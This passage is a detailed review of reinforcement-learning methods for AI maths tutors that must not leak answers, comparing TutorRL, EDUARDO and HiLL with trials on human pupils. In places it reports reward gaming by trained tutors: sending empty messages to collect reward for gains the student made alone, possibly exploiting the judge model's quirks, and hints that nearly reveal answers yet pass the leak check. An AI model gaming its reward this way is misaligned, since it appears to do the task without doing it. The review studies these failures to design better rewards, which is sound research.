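The researchers also tried two prompts for the tutor, one from TutorRL and one that set out George Pólya's four steps for solving a problem: understand it, make a plan, carry out the plan and look back.

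| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Leak rate | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private reasoning (Qwen2.5-7B) | 12.0 | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning, with reasoning reward | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning, Pólya prompt | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning, Pólya prompt and reasoning reward | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

Lee and colleagues credit private reasoning with the large improvement between the first row and the second, but the tutors that reason are also built on a different, newer 8B model, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause. The tutor in the first row may not have had any reinforcement learning. The paper lists it among the trained models but gives its reward as "None", and its results almost match the 11.3 points and 29.3% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured for the same model before training. If it was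 trained, then λ = 0.75 had almost no effect on it, which would contradict the TutorRL result.

The table also lacks a row for the 8B model before training, so it's unclear how much of its performance came from the reward.

The four reasoning tutors leaked answers at similar rates. Rewarding the reasoning made no difference with the ordinary prompt. With the Pólya prompt, leakage was 17.2% when the reasoning was rewarded and 21.4% when it was not. Lee and colleagues call this a 19.6% reduction, but the difference is 4.2 percentage points between what appear to be single runs, and TutorRL's results varied by more than that for no obvious reason.

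These leak rates can't be compared directly with TutorRL's. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing, so the trained tutors may have scored better by learning its quirks. Lee and colleagues also define the rate as the share of tutor responses that reveal the answer or key steps, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues counted conversations. If 17.2% of responses leaked independently, about 61% of conversations with five tutor responses would contain a leak. However, the judge prompt printed by Lee and colleagues calls for one verdict on a whole conversation, so the real unit is uncertain.

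### Whether less leakage must mean less help

In the most useful part of the paper, Lee and colleagues gave the tutoring prompts to four of the strongest models of the time without training them further. Some of them leaked very little while helping the student as much as the trained tutors did.

| Untrained model | Gain, ordinary prompt | Leak rate | Gain, Pólya prompt | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
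| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 0% | 34 | 0% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 33 | 12% | 35 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 9% | 39 | 11% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1 | 39% | 8 | 40% |

GPT-5.2 reached a gain of 34 points with no detected leaks, while the TutorRL tutor reached 36 points but leaked in nearly nine out of ten conversations. Even allowing for the different judges, these results make it unlikely that every reduction in leakage must reduce the student's success.

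The trade-off in TutorRL probably arises largely because the tutor was weak, and it need not hold for every tutor. A 7B model that solves about two-thirds of the problems will often fail to see why a student is stuck, and if it can't find a good question, it can only give the step away or give no useful help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own tests partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gained 33.1 points and leaked in 35.2% of conversations, while an untrained 3B model leaked in 34.6% and gained only 5.2 points.

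Gemini-3-Pro is the exception. It leaked answers about 40% of the time, yet the student's score barely improved. This is puzzling because leaks from such a strong model should have been enough to raise the score. Lee and colleagues don't explain the result, but something may have gone wrong in how the model ended or formatted its conversations.

A stronger tutor doesn't make the penalty unnecessary. GPT-5.2 avoided leaks because it followed its instructions, and nobody was rewarding it for the student's success. If a designer trained such a model with TutorRL's reward, stating the answer might raise the student's solve rate from about 25% to 95%, while guidance might raise it to between 54% and 59%. The advantage of telling over guiding would be larger than for the 7B tutor, whose answers are often wrong. With the same invented catch rates as before, λ would have to exceed about 0.4 to deter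 telling, compared with about 0.2 for a 7B tutor that has already learned to guide. A value of λ that worked for a small tutor may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

The second judge, which checks the tutor's manner, accepted only 44% to 50% of GPT-5.2's responses. Under the combined verdict, GPT-5.2 would therefore incur the penalty about half the time even if it never leaked an answer. Raising λ would then mostly teach it to write shorter messages.

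### What an over-strict tutor costs

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspected that Google's tutor LearnLM 2.0 Flash was too strict. It leaked answers in 0.9% of their test conversations and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. An earlier version, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, leaked answers in 2.6% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 1.5 points.

LearnLM also had the best teaching score in the comparison, at 6.8. The scoring model may give high scores to the manner of good teaching even when the teaching isn't working. It may also be that LearnLM teaches well but the simulated student can't make use of it.

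A trial with real pupils gives the second reading some support. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a multiple-choice maths question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM was prompted to guide the pupil to the mistake without revealing the answer.

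| Support after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who chatted with LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4), but its advantage over the hints is clear.

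This was an easier task than the TutorRL test because the pupils were working on topics from their own lessons, each question had four options, and LearnLM's prompt included the misconception behind the wrong answer. A hint may be enough for a child who has half understood a method, while Llama-3.1-8B may need to see the missing step in a problem it usually fails. If so, a designer who tunes λ on a simulated student could end up with a tutor that tells real students too much.

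The supervisors' edits show where strictness caused trouble. They approved 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. Of their edits, 44.3% (about 11% of all messages) adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described pupils who had the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. Without the supervisors, those pupils might have given up, and the results might have been worse.

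A simulated student doesn't get exasperated and takes part in all 16 turns if the tutor keeps going, so the reward never reflects the exasperation a real student might feel.

### What trials with human students add

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the best-known evidence on withholding answers, a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem.

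The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, which was GPT-4 with a short instruction to help. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
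| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same |

The GPT Base result shows the risk of rewarding a tutor for solve rate. Students scored much higher with the tutor's help and lower without it, so success during or just after tutoring can rise while learning falls. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds evidence that copying was the cause. Students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. If they had been studying its explanations, its mistakes in reasoning should have done extra harm on the matching exam problems, but no such harm was detectable.

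GPT Tutor removed the harm but showed no benefit over a textbook. Its estimated effect on the exam was −0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.013, which is consistent with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% improvement.

The two tutors differed in more than whether they withheld answers. GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. GPT Tutor wasn't very strict about withholding, since its hints could include the student's next step. EDUARDO's leak judge would probably reject some of those hints.

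Another team found a similar reversal in three experiments with maths and reading tasks. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), AI assistance improved people's performance at first but reduced their persistence and performance once they had to work alone.

Showing people the solution doesn't always hurt their learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 adults help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help on algebra and statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the difference between the two kinds of help wasn't significant. A broad leakage rule would have forbidden this help, which consisted of full worked solutions. Learners could also reveal the final answer, as PsyPost's *AI math tutor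 ChatGPT can be as effective as human help* describes.

Some successful tutors release the solution gradually. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a physics tutor that beat in-class active learning in a trial. It revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try before it showed them an answer. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a design based on guided hints improved learning outcomes by 45% over the baseline, and people didn't report a heavier workload.

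Two programming trials bear more directly on how strict to be. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave each of 132 students one of four assistants, none of which would write a complete solution. Two gave brief, direct explanations and two only asked questions. One of each pair could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their work least helpful for completing the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. Its users were also the most likely to turn to another chatbot (7 of 30, or 23%, compared with 9% to 15% for the others). With so few students, that difference could easily be chance, and so could its lower share of students who fully understood a bug they had fixed.

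*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three tutors with 131 adults on three Python tasks. One tutor answered whatever the learner asked, and another only asked questions. The third, CoMeT, first pointed to where the answer could be found, then gave a narrower hint, then a contrasting example. If the learner was still stuck, CoMeT made the one decision they were stuck on and moved on. As soon as the learner used the help, it went back to pointers.

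CoMeT frustrated people less than the questioning tutor and gave away the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six. The strictest instructions didn't produce the fewest leaks, perhaps because a tutor with no approved way to help a stuck learner sometimes gives the full answer instead. The study measured outcomes such as frustration, workload and what people delegated to the tutor, so it can't show that people learned more with CoMeT.

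Real students can also stop using the tutor. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students turned off a tutor's safeguards when they had the option. A penalty that makes a tutor slightly better for students who stay could do harm overall if many others switch to an ordinary chatbot.

Newer trials don't settle the matter. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a benefit overall, but 19 of the classes used coaches that withheld answers, while others used tools that explained concepts on demand or helped with exam practice. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes the missing experiment as future work. It would compare no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers and one that explains, then test students without any tool two weeks later.

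The human trials give good reason not to set λ to zero and some reason not to set it very high, mostly because of frustration and abandonment. They don't show whether 0.75 is better than 1.5, because all of their tutors were restrained by prompts, fine-tuning or program rules, and no trial assigned students to tutors trained with different penalties. It is also not known how a tutor's leakage rate in simulation relates to its effect on exam scores.

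### A procedure for choosing λ

Macina and colleagues claim that EDUARDO avoids this tuning by changing the student's test. For a designer who keeps TutorRL's reward, the evidence supports roughly the following:

1. Decide how much leakage is acceptable before training anything, and write down what counts. A homework tool for children who have just learned a method can probably be stricter than a tutor for adults who are returning to algebra after twenty years. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to accept whatever the best-looking run produced.

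2. Run a few hundred conversations with the untrained tutor and have people label some of them. This gives the student's solve rate with and without a leak, and how often the judges reject outright telling, near-answer hints and honest guidance. From these, calculate the lowest λ that deters each kind of leak and the highest λ at which guidance still beats saying nothing useful. If no value satisfies both, improve the judge first.

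3. Separate the leak verdicts from the verdicts on style. If most rejections are for long messages, as they might be with a model like GPT-5.2, a larger λ won't do much about leaks. A smaller penalty for style would be better.

4. Train at a few widely spaced values, such as 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and repeat each one about three times. At TutorRL's price of $400 a run, twelve runs cost $4,800. Repeating runs is a better use of money than testing 0.75 against 0.8. If runs vary by 5 points, even three at each setting can only reliably separate settings whose leakage differs by about 8 points or more.

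5. Test with a different judge, and record the whole range of results at each setting as well as the average. Then read conversations from the settings that look best. A sharp fall in leakage with almost no loss of gain is what genuine guidance would produce, but it's also what near-answer hints would produce.

6. Choose the smallest λ at which every run stays under the limit. If only the average does, the next run may not. The designer will deploy one particular model, so it's fine to pick the best run, but that model needs a fresh set of problems for its final test. The best of twelve runs on the same 500 problems will look better than it is.

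7. Check for excessive strictness by looking only at conversations where the student was still stuck after several turns. If the tutor keeps asking versions of the same question, lower λ, or change the leak rule so that the tutor may give a step after repeated real attempts. Changing the rule is usually the better fix, because a lower λ makes every leak cheaper, including the ones in the first message.

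8. Try two of the tutors, one stricter than the other, with a small group of real students. Count how many leave or open another chatbot, and give those who stay a new problem a week or two later with no tutor. Include the students who left in that test if at all possible, since a strict tutor may lose the very students who most needed help.

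## Changing the student's test so that telling stops paying

TutorRL needs a carefully sized penalty for revealing solutions because its post-test rewards the tutor for revealing them. EDUARDO changes the test instead, so that the student attempts a new problem and can't see anything the tutor wrote.

### From the conversation to the test

Macina and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the frozen student, as TutorRL does. They don't tell it to act confused, so its errors are real. The tutor sees the problem but not the answer, and can send up to 11 messages.

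In the problem about m, a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. Suppose the tutor asks what it means for m to be a root, and the student writes that m² − 2m − 7 = 0, so m² − 2m is 7 and the answer is 8.

When the conversation ends, a program replaces every tutor message with the placeholder "(hidden)", so that the transcript still looks like an ordinary chat to the student model. The student then receives the transcript and the matching problem, in which r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10. The old answer, 8, does not solve this problem, but the student can still read its own line, m² − 2m = 7, and apply the same step to the new equation.

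The student makes 16 attempts at the new problem, and the share it gets right is p_post. The researchers measured p_pre in advance by giving the student the same new problem 16 times with no conversation. The gain is

Δ = (p_post − p_pre) ÷ (1 − p_pre) if p_post is higher than p_pre

Δ = p_post − p_pre otherwise

Dividing by 1 − p_pre expresses an improvement as a share of the room for improvement. A student that goes from 6 correct attempts out of 16 to 11 has a gain of 0.5, and so does one that goes from 12 to 14.

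The tutor's reward is then

r = Δ · γ if the conversation passes both gates and Δ is positive

r = Δ if it passes both gates and Δ is zero or negative

r = −0.2 if it fails either gate

The gates are the leak judge and the correctness judge described earlier. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discourages long messages. A message of up to 150 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) gets a factor of 1. A longer message of t tokens gets 1 ÷ (1 + ((t − 150) ÷ 150)²), which is one half for a 300-token message. The program averages these factors over the conversation, giving longer messages more weight so that a tutor can't offset a long explanation with short filler messages. It does the same for the tutor's private reasoning, with a threshold of 512 tokens per message, and multiplies the two averages to get γ.

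### Why a small fixed penalty can be enough

Apart from γ, the gates work like the hard version of TutorRL's penalty with λ at 0.2. This λ would be far too low if telling raised the student's score, since the hard version needed a λ of 1.0 to deter near-answer hints in the earlier invented example.

The calculation changes if a leak and honest guidance produce the same average gain, s. The hard version's threshold was

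λ > [(1 − q)s − (1 − q0)s0] ÷ (q − q0)

With s0 equal to s, the right-hand side simplifies to −s, so even a λ of zero satisfies the condition as long as the student gains anything. The judge only has to reject leaks more often than it rejects guidance, even if it misses most of them. A weak judge would still make the lesson slower to learn, but the designer no longer needs a larger penalty for leaks that are harder to detect.

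This is the best argument for changing the test, and it explains why Macina and colleagues could use one setting for tutors of every size. The argument holds only if telling the student the solution brings no extra gain.

Because the penalty is fixed, the tutor can sometimes get a higher reward by giving the answer away. A conversation that passes both gates but lowers the student's solve rate from 0.5 to 0.25 gets a reward of −0.25, which is lower than the reward for a leak. This is probably uncommon, since the average gain is well above zero.

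In SHERPA, a tutor can work through every step except the last and still get the full reward, because Xu and colleagues leave all the accepted messages in view during the test. In EDUARDO, the student can see those steps during the test only if they wrote them down.

### Making the problem pairs

The method needs a second problem for every problem the tutor teaches. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each of TutorRL's 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems with new numbers or a new story, while keeping the structure of the solution.

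The researchers then had Gemini solve each rewritten problem in a fresh session, without seeing the intended answer, and kept the problem only if the two answers matched. They also had the student model try the original and rewritten versions 16 times each. They rejected the rewritten version if the student solved it more than 75% of the time, or if the two solve rates differed by more than 37.5 percentage points.

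This left 9,876 training pairs and 494 test pairs. The published dataset has only 8,238 training pairs and 433 test pairs because it leaves out pairs in which the student never solved one of the problems or solved one more than 90% of the time.

On average, the student solved 28.9% of the original problems and 28.0% of the new problems in the training pairs. Individual pairs match less closely, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the two solve rates. These differences have little effect on the reward, because p_pre comes from the new problem itself.

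A wrong answer still passes the checks if Gemini makes the same mistake twice, and neither check measures how much of the first solution a student could reuse without understanding it. In one pair, the first problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the second is to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. Macina and colleagues say that a student who memorised the first answer gains nothing on the second problem. That's true of the number 53, but a student who has copied down 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 already has four of the five prime factors of 34,034, which is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17.

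### What survives the hiding

The program hides text based on who wrote it, so it can't distinguish a line the student worked out from one copied from the tutor. If the student repeats something the tutor said, the student's copy stays in the transcript. A copied answer would earn full marks if the test used the original problem. Using a new problem makes that answer useless, though a copied method can still help.

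In the example with m, the tutor could explain the whole solution and ask the student to write it out. The student's notes would contain m² − 2m = 7 whether it copied the solution or worked it out, and it would probably do about as well on the problem about r.

Macina and colleagues justify the hiding with research showing that people remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read. That is a good reason to want a tutor that makes students write. But the frozen student only rereads its notes during the test, so a line it copied helps exactly as much as the same line worked out alone. The correctness judge's rule against dictated speech is meant to prevent such copying, so the designer is again relying on a judge.

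The student can also improve without being taught, because it first writes down its own thoughts about a similar problem and can see those notes during the test. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors send messages with no content and get rewarded for gains the student made alone. Their correctness judge now also rejects conversations in which the tutor never engages with the problem.

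An accidental result gives a rough idea of the size of this free gain. The untrained 4B model often used up its token allowance on private reasoning, so 70% of its messages to the student were empty. The student still gained 0.10, compared with 0.25 with the trained 4B tutor. Some of that 0.10 must come from the messages that weren't empty, but a fair part of the gain with the trained tutor may need hardly any tutoring. A control tutor that only ever wrote "go on" would show how much.

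### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the 4B tutor four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing. They tested all four tutors on the 494 held-out problems and always hid the tutor's words when measuring the gain on the new problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged leakage and teaching quality.

| Training method | Gain on the new problem | Conversations with a leak | Teaching score (1 to 5) | Preferred to a human teacher |
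|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Student tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 | 65% |

The last column shows how often MathTutorBench's scoring model rated the tutor's next message higher than the one a human teacher wrote, in conversations from the MathDial dataset.

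Students' gains on the new problem were practically identical with and without the gates, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. But without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations (95% interval 57% to 65%), nearly twice as often as with them (95% interval 27% to 35%).

Macina and colleagues conclude that the new test removes the benefit of telling but doesn't penalize it. The student gains about 0.24 whether it builds the solution or copies it, and training doesn't remove a habit that carries no penalty. The penalty for telling comes from the gates instead.

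The size of the reward's random error supports this. With 16 attempts at a typical problem, the gain from a single conversation has a standard error of about 0.17, so a difference of 0.02 between telling and guiding would be lost in the noise. Failing a gate lowers the reward by about 0.44, from about 0.24 to −0.2, so the judges have to provide nearly all the pressure against telling.

However, the evidence that telling makes no difference to the reward is indirect, because the table compares averages for whole tutors, which differ in more than how often they tell. A more direct test would compare conversations that leaked with those that didn't, for the same tutor and problem. It's also unclear whether training without the gates raised leakage to 61% or lowered it. The untrained model leaked in 17% of conversations, but some of its messages were empty and so couldn't leak, which means that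 figure isn't a useful baseline.

When the student was tested on the tutored problem, leakage rose to 47%, even though the gates and the hiding were still in place. This is expected if students copy, because a final answer in the student's notes is then also the right answer to the test, and the tutor is again rewarded for revealing it, which the judge forbids. This run's tutor also had the lowest teaching scores. The 16-point gap between 47% and 31% is the best evidence that testing on a new problem itself reduces leakage.

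In the run that left the tutor's words visible, about 27% of the tutor's messages were empty, and 40% of its conversations ran out of space before they finished. Because of these failures, the run's 13% leakage rate doesn't show whether hiding the tutor's words increases or reduces leakage. The value of hiding them, EDUARDO's most unusual feature, is still largely unknown.

These results come from one run per version at one model size. TutorRL's results suggest that leakage can vary by about 5 points between identical runs. If EDUARDO's runs vary by a similar amount, we can trust the effect of the gates, and the effect of the new problem is probably real.

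### The same method at four sizes

Macina and colleagues used the same settings to train tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. A typical run consists of 100 updates, each with 256 conversations, and takes 10 to 12 hours on eight large GPUs. The student and the judge run on separate machines.

| Tutor | Gain before training | Gain after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
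| 4B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 17% (unreliable) | 31% |
| 9B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 23% (unreliable) | 25% |
| 14B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 98% | 32% |
| 27B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 9% | 9% |

Only the 14B tutor clearly leaked less after training. The 27B tutor leaked about as often as before, and the three smaller ones still gave away the solution in a quarter to a third of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no tutor training of this kind, leaked in 5% and 7% of conversations.

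EDUARDO's best tutor, the 27B model, held leakage at 9% while the student's gain rose. That is worth something, because leakage by TutorRL's tutor rose from 29% to nearly 90% when nothing restrained it. But since training held the 27B tutor's leakage steady rather than lowering it, the low figure mostly reflects the model it started from.

The leaks that remain with smaller penalties are harder to explain, given the argument that a penalty of any size should be enough. Training and testing used different models as judges, so training may never have penalised some of these leaks. The training runs may also have been too short.

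Every tutor also trained with the same simulated student. In their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that a tutor trained this way can learn shortcuts that work only on that student. Macina and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They also tested their tutors with other students and on other benchmarks, where the tutors mostly did well. The 27B tutor scored 0.79 on MathTutorBench, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.80. However, those benchmarks rate the tutor's messages and don't measure what anyone learned from them.

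A transfer test for a simulated student is also very different from one for a person. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether that learning carried over to new material or lasted.

### What the tutor learned to do

The TutorMoments benchmark produced the earlier figures showing that EDUARDO gives fewer explanations and asks for justification more often. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced maths teachers mark points in real tutoring sessions where the tutor should either give more support or ask more of the student. At each point, a model replaces the human tutor and sends three messages, while another model plays the student. A judge model then sorts the tutor model's actions into 13 types.

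The rise in requests for justification is the most encouraging result, because the reward has no term for them. Macina and colleagues think the tutor learned that reasons the student writes down are useful in the test. That is plausible, but the training prompt also included the advice that students remember best what they put into their own words, and the tutor may partly have learned to follow it.

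The larger rise, in guiding questions, is harder to interpret because the category doesn't separate good questions from leading ones. The category, "Guiding/funneling questions toward an answer", includes questions that steer the student to the next step without asking for a reason. EDUARDO's leak judge should reject the worst of these.

Meanwhile, the share of moves in which the tutor stepped back and let the student work alone fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues attribute this to each conversation covering only one problem, so the tutor gets no reward for preparing the student to solve the next one alone. The correctness judge may also discourage stepping back, because it fails conversations that leave a student's mistake unaddressed.

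The 27B tutor is also slow to end conversations. It sent an average of 9.5 messages per conversation, out of a possible 11, and ended only 53% of conversations itself, down from 82% before training. The factor γ depends on the length of each message, not the number of messages, so it does not penalize an extra short question. The pupils who grew tired of LearnLM's questions might not keep answering for as long as a simulated student does.

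Praise and encouragement stayed rare, at 2.0% of moves, because the reward gives no credit for them.

TutorMoments also gives each tutor scores from 0 to 1. Macina and colleagues ran the benchmark with a plain prompt and again with a prompt that explained what it measures.

| Tutor and prompt | Support when needed | Asking more when the student is ready | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
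| Untrained 27B, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO 27B, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Untrained 27B, with criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO 27B, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Training improved every score under the plain prompt. But explaining the criteria to the untrained model improved the scores about as much, and seems to have worked better for getting it to ask more of the student. There were only 100 scenarios, so small differences mean little. EDUARDO's clearer advantage is speed, since under the plain prompt it used roughly 155 tokens of private reasoning per message, compared with about 970 for the untrained model.

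The middle column deserves extra caution. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic scorers caught only 43% to 55% of the moments when teachers saw a tutor asking more of a student. They didn't test the model that Macina and colleagues used as their judge.

### Rewarding hints that still help after they are gone

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem outside tutoring. Its system, HiLL, trains one model to write hints for a second model, the reasoner, which is learning to solve maths problems. Training changes the reasoner's weights, unlike those of a simulated student. The reasoner later has to solve problems without hints.

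HiLL steps in only when the reasoner fails a problem in all eight attempts, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. The hint writer sees the problem, one failed attempt and the correct solution, and writes four hints. The reasoner then tries the problem eight times with each hint. A hint that reveals the final answer or a key intermediate result earns −0.2, the same as failing one of EDUARDO's gates. Any other hint earns

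R = [1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸] · exp(−ρ ÷ 0.3)

Here p is the share of the eight attempts that succeed with the hint. The bracketed term is the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures, which GRPO requires. It is 0.99 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 1, so a hint that makes every attempt succeed gets no reward.

The other factor depends on what Xia and colleagues call hint reliance. For a correct solution that the reasoner wrote with the hint,

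ρ = log P(solution given problem and hint) − log P(solution given problem alone)

They average this over the correct solutions and treat negative values as zero. If the reasoner would have been just as likely to write the solution without the hint, ρ is zero and the hint keeps its full reward. If the solution is plausible only with the hint, ρ is large and the reward shrinks. Xia and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that fails to simplify an expression. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step the reasoner might have tried anyway, while writing out the factors does the step for it.

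They also prove that the success rate without the hint is at least p · e^(−ρ), where p is now the true success rate with the hint. If the reasoner succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 0.7, it must succeed at least about 25% of the time without one. If ρ is 3, the guaranteed minimum is about 2.5%.

To test the reliance term, they trained the system with and without it. The table gives the reasoner's average accuracy without hints on six sets of maths problems.

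| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance term | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Full HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The term added 0.9 and 1.5 points. These gains are small, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by the same accuracy they report. But with both models, the full system also had the higher average on two tests that go beyond mathematics. Without the term, reliance climbed steadily during training. The researchers also tried three values for the constant that is 0.3 in the formula, and all three worked better than leaving the term out.

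The hints changed as well. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the full system's 18-word hint suggested using a parameter and then eliminating it. The version without the term produced a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The reasoner succeeded in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one. Yet across all the problems, the full system, which favoured hints like the short one, produced the better reasoner.

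### How far this carries over to tutoring

HiLL's measure could be applied to a simulated student fairly easily. A program would compare how probable the student's correct solution is when the tutor's messages are visible and when they are hidden. This would give a graded measure of dependence instead of a judge's yes or no. It couldn't be used with real students, since nobody can calculate the probability that a child would have written a particular solution.

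In training, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the solution so that long solutions don't count for more. This version, which the proof doesn't cover, penalizes short leaks only lightly. Suppose a hint makes the right final number 50 times more likely but changes nothing else in a 400-token solution. Its reliance per token is about 0.01, and the hint keeps 97% of its reward. A hint about method that makes every token 10% more likely keeps only 73%.

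One of the paper's own examples may show the effect. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. Xia and colleagues print the full system's hint as an example of conceptual guidance, but it ends by describing the answer as "a result just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint is slightly wrong but almost gives the answer away. It evidently passed the leak check, so HiLL, like EDUARDO, still needs a good separate check for leaks.

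Later work also suggests that measuring each hint isn't enough. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoner can keep getting better at solving problems with hints without getting better at solving them alone. On an 8B model, accuracy without hints was 47.6% after ordinary GRPO and 49.4% after HiLL. The paper's method, which gives hinted attempts less weight as the model starts to succeed unaided, reached 53.8%. When that weight was kept fixed, accuracy fell to 45.0%, lower than with ordinary GRPO, which uses no hints.

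EDUARDO's new problems are all close variants of the original ones, so a test on them might not reveal this kind of harm. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared training with and without hints that named the key idea or supplied pseudocode. With hints, the model fit its practice problems in less than half as many steps. At the same level of fit, the models did about equally well on close variants, but those trained with hints did worse on more distant problems.

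A tutor's help should fade as the student improves, but EDUARDO's tutor learned never to withdraw its help. If Macina and colleagues are right that this comes from ending each exercise after one problem, a designer could let the conversation run over several related problems and hide the tutor's words only before the last one. The student could then benefit from trying a problem alone before the test.

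## Checking a reported leakage rate

In 2025, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported that an untrained tutor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaked the answer in 29% of conversations. In 2026, Macina and colleagues, a team that includes two of the earlier researchers, tested the same model on nearly the same problems and reported 93%. The weights were identical, so the 64-point gap must come from how the two teams ran and judged the conversations.

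### Judging the tutor again

Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL-7B, the published tutor, and found leaks in 83% of its conversations. The original paper reported rates between 5% and 25% for tutors trained with a penalty, but the two tests differed in several ways.

| | TutorRL paper (2025) | EDUARDO paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rule | Rejects mainly full answers and full solutions | Also rejects naming the method too early |
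| Test judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Judge's input | Conversation only | Conversation, problem and correct answer |
| Tutor's instructions | Never reveal the answer | Also don't name the method before an attempt |
| Student's instructions | Act like a student and cooperate | Start with your own thoughts and cooperate |
| Most tutor messages allowed | About 8 | 11 |
| Tutor tested | Every training run | The published model |

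The entries for EDUARDO's rule and judge input assume that Gemini received the same leak instructions as the training judge. The paper implies this but doesn't state it. Both tests used the same student model.

The table doesn't show how much each difference contributed, because they all changed at once. But longer conversations alone probably can't explain a rate of 93%. If the untrained model was equally likely to leak in each of eight messages, a 29% rate per conversation implies about 4% per message, and three more messages would raise the conversation rate only to about 38%.

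The stricter rule is a more likely cause, but it may not be the whole explanation. Gemini also scored each tutor's teaching from 1 to 5, where 2 means the tutor reveals the answer or walks through most of the solution after brief guidance. The untrained model averaged 1.92 and TutorRL-7B averaged 2.26. If they had only mentioned factoring too soon, they should have scored higher. Gemini didn't give every tutor a low score, since it gave the largest EDUARDO model 4.50.

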